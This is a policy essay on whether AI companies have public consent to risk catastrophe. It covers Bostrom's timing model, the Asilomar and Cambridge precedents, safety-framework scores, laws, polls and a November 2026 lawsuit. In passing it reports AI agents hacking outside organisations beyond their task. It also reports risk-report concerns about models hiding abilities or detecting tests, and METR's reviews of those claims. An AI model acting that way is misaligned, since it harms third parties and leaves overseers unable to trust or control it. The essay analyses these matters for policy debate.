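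Mowshowitz (2026) gives a good reply to Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can lead a "race to the top" on standards, it pushes its competitors to run both races. He thinks this does more harm than good, because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one. If so, Anthropic could fall back a little and keep much of its influence.

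Every company in the race can offer the same defence, and each would judge for itself how careful it is, so the unilateralist's curse applies here too.

Compton and Oppenheimer reasoned similarly about Germany in 1942, but AI developers have better evidence that their rivals exist. The physicists were guessing about a programme that Germany largely gave up that summer, whereas anyone can try a competing chatbot and see how good it is.

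In other ways the physicists had a better excuse than AI developers. They worked in secret, so they did not prompt Germany to work faster, although Soviet spies at Los Alamos did help a later rival. AI companies announce their models, and their competitors respond. The physicists also could not negotiate with Hitler, while the heads of American AI companies can meet and sign an agreement. A German bomb would have threatened the Allies and helped Germany, but an AI that nobody could control would kill its own makers too. Each rival therefore has a selfish reason to accept limits, provided it believes the others will keep to them.

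China is harder to bring into such an agreement. But Amodei himself, by Mowshowitz's account, now says that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, and both points are arguments for going more slowly.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, every delay in developing AI will mean that people die of diseases it could have cured.

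Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, turns this thought into a calculation. He rejects Russell's comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during surgery but will die soon without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since 170,000 people already die every day.

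His simplest model counts only people alive now and assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average. It also assumes that superintelligence would lead to medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate a person would live for another 1,400 years or so on average. The choice is between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. If *x* is the chance that it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

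*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent, a far higher limit than Aaronson's 2 percent. Even a launch with a 90 percent chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which people would live another 60 years instead of 40. The same formula then gives a limit of 33 percent, which is still above most of the estimates that AI insiders have given.

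These figures compare launching now with never launching, but developers could also wait and make the technology safer. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly death rate before the launch and a risk of catastrophe that falls as safety research advances. In his model, launching as soon as possible is generally best if the risk starts low. If it starts higher, the best delay is usually a few years, and it is longest when safety research makes slow but real progress. If the risk is extremely high and research hardly reduces it, never launching is best. Under many assumptions, Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

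At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of the world's population. Those are the most lives that could be lost by delaying superintelligence for a year, even if it could prevent every death from its first day. If a year of safety research cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent, it would save 80 million lives on average, so by this rough estimate the delay would be worth it.

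Bostrom's model treats everyone's yearly risk of death as constant. If people have 40 years left on average, that risk has to be 2.5 percent, about three times the actual death rate, which would overstate the harm of a short delay. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, well used, could "greatly reduce the risk". Anyone who accepts both Amodei's judgment and Bostrom's method should want to wait.

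Bostrom acknowledges that the model also leaves out everyone not yet born. He cites a paper he wrote in 2003 showing that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely. In a note to the version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he posted on a forum, he stresses that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors.

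Bostrom's calculation leaves out consent. He compares developing superintelligence to a heart operation, which the patient can choose for himself. Superintelligence would put eight billion people at risk, and most of them have not been asked to consent.

People's answers would differ, because the same gamble suits some much better than others. Suppose superintelligence would give everyone 20 extra years. An 80-year-old who could otherwise expect 8 more years would gain from the gamble as long as the risk of extinction was below 71 percent. For a ten-year-old who could expect another 65, the limit would be about 24 percent. At a risk of 50 percent, the 80-year-old would want to launch and the child's parents would want to prevent it, and both would have calculated correctly. Some people would also refuse a longer life for themselves if it meant a serious chance that their grandchildren would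 die. A company can't use an average over the whole population to decide which of these people it may overrule.

### Consent by use

People choose to use chatbots, and many pay for them. This can look like implied consent to the risk, much as boarding a bus implies agreement to pay the fare.

Using a chatbot is not informed consent to the risks of AI, because users may not understand those risks and are not free to refuse them. An accountant who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet may never have heard that anyone at the company thinks AI could kill her. Even if she has read Hubinger's post, the danger he described comes mostly from models that nobody has built yet. Her subscription covers the model she is using now, and signing up for it did not involve agreeing to the risk from future ones.

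A person who uses an AI product cannot refuse the risk of extinction, because cancelling a subscription protects nobody from it. Even if using the product did count as consent, the user would be consenting only for herself, and not for people who have never used a computer.

Her subscription does show that she finds the product useful, which counts as a benefit, along with the cures Amodei hopes for. Subscribing may also make her slightly responsible for the race, since her money helps pay for the next model, but a person can contribute to a danger without having agreed to it.

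### Consent through governments

Elected governments know what the companies are doing and have let them continue. This is a better argument than consent by use, because a government can bind people who disagree. The situation also differs from 1945, when Truman probably never heard that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. The White House has heard the warnings about AI and has met with the companies to discuss them.

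But the American government has not said that it accepts a 10 percent, or even a 1 percent, chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". A government that lets work go ahead because it considers the danger exaggerated has not agreed to the danger that the developers describe. Similarly, if a patient signs for an operation believing it is routine, while the surgeon privately thinks one patient in ten dies of it, the patient has not consented to that risk.

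Sacks also holds the developers responsible for safety and regards the decision as theirs, so they can't defend themselves by saying that the government made it for them. The accord that the companies signed at the White House on 29 September did not change this, because it was voluntary. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as a promise to "self-police".

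A government would also need enough information to judge, and much of the evidence is confidential. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Officials could ask to see such evidence in private, as they do with military secrets, but voters could not.

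Even a fully informed American decision would speak for only about 4 percent of the world's people, a smaller share than in 1945.

### The view that the danger is invented

The science writer Philip Ball thinks the public should stop taking the developers' word for the danger. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he responded to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate by complaining that journalists had barely asked where such claims came from. He writes that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand. People now assume that those who make the technology know best. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

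If Ball is right, nobody needs to consent to extinction by AI, just as nobody needed to consent to atmospheric ignition if Bethe was right. Bethe wrote that ignition was not a matter of probabilities, and Ball similarly writes that the real answer to the AI companies is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

Bethe and Ball had very different reasons, however. Bethe could say how fast hot air loses energy, and another physicist could check the figure. Ball's argument is mainly about who is making the claim and why people believe it, but a claim can be true even if it comes from an interested party and fits a long tradition of stories about thinking machines.

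The source of a claim matters more when nothing else supports it. Bethe's personality was irrelevant to his calculation, but anyone relying on Hubinger's estimate has to decide how far to trust the judgment of someone who spends his working life on the problem. Ball is right that building a technology does not make a person good at forecasting its effects on the world. The claim that the industry imposed the whole idea is less convincing, because Ball himself mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI, and Geoffrey Hinton's decision to leave Google so that he could speak more freely.

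AI companies cannot easily defend themselves by dismissing the risk as "panic", as Sacks does, because their own leaders reject such scepticism. Amodei, for example, could not say that Anthropic endangers nobody without taking back much of what he has written.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A position between Ball's and Hubinger's is that AI may become dangerous but present models are not. Anthropic argued for this in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage in any case. The report also lists ways this could be wrong. Models might hide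 more ability than Anthropic believes, notice more often that they are being tested, or change suddenly as they grow larger. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

In October, METR published an outside opinion on these claims, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to its success in training the models to behave well. They judged the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

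The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts out, but did neither. Even so, this is more outside checking than anyone is known to have arranged before the first atomic test.

METR's reason for agreeing sounds a little like the physicists' point that their bomb was too small to ignite the air. But the physicists could calculate their margin of safety. No one can say how capable a dangerous AI would be or how far the models of July 2026 fell short of it, and the companies are working to make each model more capable than the last. Such a margin can shrink quickly. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed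 Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

"Low" is also imprecise, since it could describe a chance of one in a million or one in a thousand. The reviews are a fair answer to the charge that using Anthropic's July models was reckless, but they don't support building models that lack the same limits.

### What Amodei wants governments to do

In his September essay, Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly, because AI had begun to help build its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed by the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to its task. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

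He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wrote that more time would also allow public debate, and that "society must have a say in how this technology is used".

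In November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set a "speed limit", a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to help develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen report that he suggested the government should be able to block the training or release of a model. He still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

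Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the September call within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported its direction. On the day the November essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control. Despite this agreement that somebody should set limits, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's own proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

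Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules written to suit itself. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can absorb and a small one cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks had already told the companies in September to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wanted to rely on product liability, under which people can sue a company whose product harms them, instead of a system of official approval.

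The charge has some merit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports slowing down but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed limiting it. A leader usually gains if everyone has to slow down. Still, the parts of the plan would affect companies differently. A small firm might struggle to pay for resident evaluators, but a waiting period would most hurt the company with the best new model. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and alter.

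Liability, like compensation, is no use after extinction. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. That seems right for smaller disasters too, since a company can cause far more damage than it could pay for.

### Asking for rules while carrying on

Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", and if Anthropic stopped by itself, other developers might overtake it. His position is similar to that of a man who votes for higher taxes but doesn't send the government extra money. The man is consistent, because he thinks everyone should pay and his contribution alone would achieve little.

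But asking for rules does not by itself excuse AI developers. Suppose a factory owner empties poison into a river while lobbying for a law against it. His campaign is sincere and it helps, but his neighbours would reasonably tell him to stop now, because the poison harms them in the meantime. He would have a defence only if his factory kept a worse polluter off the river. AI developers likewise need to show that their presence lowers the total risk, and they have not shown it.

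The developers' proposals concede much of what the critics say. If Amodei thinks a government should be able to block a model, he can hardly think the decision is his to make.

However, a power to block a model is weaker than a requirement for permission, because work goes ahead unless officials find a reason to stop it, and their ignorance or delay favours the company. If companies need permission, work waits until they have made their case. Altman and Brockman's thresholds come closer to this, since companies would have to prove their safeguards first, but it remains unclear who would judge the proof and how much risk would be acceptable.

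Anthropic also seems to have asked for weaker rules in private than the essays call for. Calvin, in criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces, says a draft bill the company shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled this better. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

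Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down on its own. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the minimum that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require, so for now the company is working to a standard he considers too low.

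VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after his first essay. Even if Congress passed everything he asked for, the American government would hold the power to stop a model. People in Brazil would have to wait for the international agreements in his third step. He warned that some of the steps might be much harder than others.

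## Whether the public has been asked, and how it could be

Most people have never had a chance to decide how much risk from AI they would accept. Biologists and astronomers have faced a similar problem. In the 1970s biologists paused research they feared might create a new disease, and one American city then appointed ordinary residents to judge the research. Since about 2005, astronomers have argued over whether signals to other stars could bring an attack on Earth, but they haven't settled who should decide whether to send them.

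### The biologists' pause

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from bacteria. Berg planned to put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until other biologists persuaded him that it might escape from the laboratory. As AI Impacts recounts, the National Academy of Sciences then formed a committee under Berg, which in 1974 asked biologists to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Not all of them thought this was necessary, but they complied.

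In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to lift the moratorium. Nearly all were scientists, with a few lawyers and officials. The organisers also invited twelve journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after Watergate. The journalists could report the decision but not help make it, and the organisers invited nobody to speak for people who lived near the laboratories.

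Those at the meeting agreed that most of the research could go ahead under strict rules, but not experiments with highly dangerous organisms or toxic genes. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, made the rules a condition of its grants, but a company spending its own money could ignore them.

Berg said in 2015 that the committee had privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that "nobody could say zero risk". David Hawkins reportedly told Ellsberg much the same about the first atomic test. Unlike the physicists, the biologists stopped, partly because they had no theory for calculating the danger. In 2007 Berg said that they had overestimated the danger, but that caution had been sensible without data.

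Asilomar is good evidence that competing scientists can stop work when their colleagues ask them to. But their field was small, many of them depended on the same funder, and they could expect a decision within months. AI companies have no common funder, and they carried on when an open letter in March 2023 asked them to pause for six months.

### The Cambridge review board

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for some of the riskier experiments that the new rules allowed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council asked for a halt to this work while a board of residents examined it. The eight members of the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, included a nurse, a physician, an engineer and a former mayor.

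The board met for more than a hundred hours. Its members had to choose between experts who disagreed. George Wald and David Baltimore, Nobel laureates who both worked in Cambridge, took opposite sides. At one session the scientists argued their cases as if before a jury. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead with more safeguards than the national rules required, and the council made those safeguards law the following month. The members wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it.

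This came close to collective authorisation. An elected council appointed the board, it could have refused permission, and its decision bound Harvard. The case also weakens two common objections to asking the public: that lay people cannot follow the science and that they will always refuse.

But the board had authority only within the city, and a dangerous microbe would have spread beyond it. People in Boston, across the river, had no vote. A similar board in San Francisco could examine the AI companies based there, but it would represent about one in every 10,000 of the people at risk.

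### Messages to other stars

Most astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence only listen. Around 2005 some of them became keen to send powerful signals too. Others feared that a hostile civilisation might hear. A 2006 article in *Nature* called the risks small but worth taking seriously. Supporters of transmitting replied that any advanced civilisation could probably detect Earth's ordinary radio signals already, so a deliberate message would add little danger.

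David Brin, a science fiction author involved in the debate, wanted a conference on the risks and complained that most of the field had ignored the request. He considered going to journalists but preferred to settle the matter among colleagues, because publicity might damage the whole field.

In 2007 a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a rule that an international body "broadly representative of Humankind" should decide whether to send messages to extraterrestrials. According to AI Impacts, the committee never adopted it. Under the academy's principles, as updated in 2010, astronomers who detect a signal should not reply without the consent of a representative body such as the United Nations, but the principles don't cover sending new messages. In 2015 a group of 28 scientists and business leaders, including Elon Musk, called for a worldwide discussion before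 anyone transmitted again. At least one group sent a message in 2017.

The proposed rule was weak in practice because the body it described did not exist and the committee had no way to stop anyone with a large enough transmitter from using it. A single enthusiast could act for the whole planet, which made this a clear case of the unilateralist's curse.

As in this case, several AI developers can each go ahead alone. But training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and billions of dollars, so governments can find the companies doing it much more easily than they could find every radio telescope with a transmitter.

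### The companies' safety policies

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish policies for managing catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company consults the public, or seeks available guidance from regulators, when deciding how much risk to tolerate.

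| Company | Overall score | Defining how much risk it tolerates | Consulting the public or regulators about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 7% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 9% | 0% |
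| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% |

Google DeepMind earned its 10 percent for saying it draws on research and on information shared through industry forums. Neither involves asking the public, so all twelve companies failed on that point.

These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company may do more than it promises. Some have consulted the public about other things. In 2023, for example, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, to ask about a thousand Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. They did not ask whether people accept a chance that the chatbot's successors will kill them.

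Under this scoring system, a company that consulted the public perfectly would add less than one percentage point to its overall score. Consultation counts for half of a category that makes up 20 percent of a larger one. That larger category makes up 35 percent of a quarter of the total.

The companies have also not stated a risk clearly enough for the public to accept or reject. Stelling and colleagues found that none of them defines its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, whereas Compton did name a number, if Pearl Buck reported him correctly. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it is unclear what chance of such harm the company would accept. Google DeepMind declines to set explicit acceptance criteria for misalignment, the danger that most worries people like Hubinger.

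According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the companies instead set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of an ability, such as hacking, that trigger extra safeguards. This is easier than estimating the chance of a disaster, but a capability is only a rough stand-in for a risk. A model that can help design a weapon is more dangerous when the ingredients are easy to buy, and a threshold based on the model alone doesn't account for this.

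Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect. If five companies each compare their next model with a rival's latest one, all five can truthfully report little added risk while the total keeps rising, and none has to ask whether the total is acceptable.

In aviation, by contrast, Ziosi and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. The chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. For AI, they cite proposals to let the public help set the criteria, for instance through panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome.

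### Starr's limit on the experts

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) object that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over a decision that belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the modern study of risk. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should only work out how large a risk is. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts also decide whether everyone else should accept the risk.

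By this standard, an AI researcher may estimate a 10 percent chance of extinction without having any authority to run the risk.

The boundary is harder to draw in practice. Starr himself recommended a limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. An expert can reasonably suggest a number, as long as someone else is free to reject it. Khlaaf and West write that American safety limits came largely from broad democratic deliberation, but this seems to overstate the public's role. Ziosi and colleagues trace the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft to a 1988 document from the aviation regulator, and few passengers have heard of it. Still, the regulator's officials answered to an elected government and did not sell aircraft, which is much better than letting manufacturers choose.

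Khlaaf and West write mainly about military AI and call the existential risks from AI "speculative". They think companies have used these risks, along with a supposed arms race with China, to justify weaker safety standards. They would therefore reject the premise of Coxon's complaint about gambling with everyone's lives but agree with much of his conclusion about who should decide.

### Who sets the limit under current law

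The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. A company can show that it complies by signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, the company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin for mistakes, and gives its reasons for going ahead with a model. The EU's AI Office can examine this reasoning. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine companies and restrict models.

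So the company proposes a limit, and officials can challenge it. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, although legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own thresholds. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

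This gives companies a reason to be vague, since they can obey the law by promising very little and keeping their word, but can be fined if they make a strict promise and fall short.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed would have let the state overrule a company's judgment by banning the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act much closer to California's. When it takes effect, which is due in January 2027, developers will have to publish frameworks and report serious incidents promptly, but they will choose their own limits, as in California.

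None of these laws sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. Legislators have required companies to publish a policy on how much risk is acceptable, but have let the companies decide what that policy should be.

### What polls can and cannot establish

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. Sixty-four percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 percent favoured the current fast, largely unregulated development.

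British respondents gave similar answers. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 87 percent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

Campaign groups paid for both polls and chose the questions. But Gallup found a similar attitude with a very different partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. In the spring of 2025, they asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between rules and speed, and 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly.

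The wording still matters a great deal. "Until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with, since few people want anything released before it is safe. The 64 percent also includes both people who would welcome superhuman AI after enough testing and people who never want it. Mentioning either cures for cancer or Hubinger's 10 percent in the question might have changed the result.

None of these questions measures what chance of extinction people would accept. To find out, a pollster would have to offer several probabilities, state what people would get in return, and check that they understood the numbers. The answers would probably depend on how the risk was presented, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone sounds negligible to many people until it is described as 8,000 expected deaths.

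Even a perfect poll would not be a mandate. The 2,000 people in a sample have no authority to accept a risk for anyone else and bear no responsibility for the result. Most of them answer in seconds, without hearing the evidence. A government can also legally ignore a poll, unlike an election.

However, polls are evidence against the claim that the public has tacitly agreed. A company needs people's permission to put them at risk, and they don't need a mandate to refuse. If most people in two of the countries most involved in frontier AI say they want it proved safe first, a developer cannot plausibly treat their silence between elections as consent.

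The Future of Life Institute published its *Superintelligence Statement* in October 2025, the same month as its poll results. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

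The two conditions match Ellsberg's two complaints about Trinity, that the gamble was bad and that the public had no say. Because the statement requires both, scientists could not lift the ban alone, even if they all agreed that superintelligence was safe. The statement is stricter than the revised version of Ellsberg's principle, which requires no special permission once independent experts have ruled out a danger. One reason for the stricter rule is the disruption that Häggström expects even if the companies succeed.

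The statement does not define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 60 percent in an American poll, a vote in Congress or approval by most of the world's governments. That vagueness probably made it easier for Bannon and Hinton to sign the same document, but someone would have to define the term before the ban could end. Otherwise supporters of superintelligence would claim buy-in as soon as a favourable poll appeared, and opponents would never accept that there was enough.

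### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits they seek would apply to more capable systems, and that they also want to bar AI from conducting or directing research into such systems by itself.

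The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The groups list five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- building AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence
- releasing powerful models that could cause a catastrophe
- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their makers may be unable to contain

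They also argue that the companies are causing a public nuisance, a legal term for interfering with the health, safety or property of the community.

Existing law supports some claims on the list more directly than others. Breaking into somebody's computer is already a crime for a person, so the groups can point to an existing rule, though they would still have to show that a company is responsible for what its agent did. No California statute forbids building superintelligence, so to win on that point the groups would have to persuade a judge that a general law about business conduct covers it.

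Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) quotes Amodei's 25 percent figure and other executives' warnings, and adds, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Altman may have been half joking, so the remark is as hard to interpret as Fermi's bets.

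More useful evidence comes from a document Anthropic filed for its share sale two days before the suit. According to the complaint, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. Companies have a legal duty to describe risks honestly in such filings, so this warning is unlikely to be a joke or a publicity stunt. It also weakens the case for David Sacks's proposal to rely on lawsuits after the event.

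Under this California law, private parties can sue only if they have lost money or property. A chance of dying in a future catastrophe does not count, which is consistent with Judith Thomson's argument that exposing someone to a risk need not injure them. The four charities bringing the case therefore base their right to sue on the staff and money they say they had to divert from other work to deal with the dangers of AI, rather than on the risk to everybody's lives. California's highest court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when a medical association sued an insurance company.

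By the day after the filing, no judge had ruled and none of the companies had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny. In a related case, Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. This legal risk helps explain why Amodei wants governments to make such agreements lawful.

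If the nonprofits won, the judge would have decided what existing law forbids, but Californians would still not have decided what chance of extinction from AI they would accept. An order to stop would, however, require the companies to persuade a legislature to let them continue, whereas now opponents of frontier AI must persuade a legislature to restrain them. A defeat would show even less about public consent, because the groups might lose simply because they had not suffered a financial injury.

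### Routes to a mandate

A mandate to take such a risk could come from a national law, a licence, a citizens' assembly or a treaty. Each would bind different people and leave others out.

| Route | Whom it would bind | Whom it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| National law | Companies working in that country, and voters on the losing side | People in every other country |
| Licensing | Any company that needs a licence to train or release a model | Foreign companies out of reach, and the public if there are no open hearings |
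| Citizens' assembly | Nobody, unless a government commits itself to follow the result | Everyone who is not selected, although a fair lottery gives each person the same chance |
| Treaty | Governments that join, and the companies they control | Countries that stay out, and people whose governments do not represent them |

A legislature has the clearest authority to accept a risk on behalf of its own citizens, but it would have to state the risk openly and vote on it. Congress funded the Manhattan Project when most members did not know they were paying for a bomb, and a vote to fund data centres would be no better evidence that today's members accept a chance of extinction. Legislators cannot examine every new model, but they could set the highest acceptable risk and leave a regulator to apply that limit.

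Licensing would do this, and nuclear power offers a precedent. In 1986, after several years of public comment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals for reactors. One was that the risk of an accident at a plant should add no more than a tenth of one percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. Anyone could read the goal and argue that it was too lax. The commission could estimate a reactor's risk by studying its pumps and valves, but an AI regulator given a limit of one in a million would have no reliable way to tell whether a model met it. For now, a licence might have to depend on something easier to check, such as whether independent evaluators agree that a model lacks the ability to escape human control.

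Regulators also work closely with the companies they supervise and may come to share their outlook. Open hearings would help, as would licences that expire unless the company renews them.

Citizens' assemblies suit the question of how much risk to accept, because their members have time to learn about it. Organisers choose the members by lottery so that they resemble the population in age, sex and income. In Ireland, 99 citizens heard evidence on abortion over several months from late 2016 and recommended changing the constitution. Their role was advisory, and the final decision went to voters, who approved the change in a referendum in 2018.

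A lottery can also choose people from more than one country. In 2021 a Global Assembly on the climate brought together 100 people, chosen roughly in proportion to where the world's population lives. This gave farmers in Brazil and India a kind of representation that they do not get from the US Congress. But governments at that year's climate summit had no duty to follow the assembly's advice, and few people have heard of it. For an assembly on AI, governments would need to make a promise in advance, for example that none of them would license a model above some level of risk until the assembly had reported and that government had responded in public.

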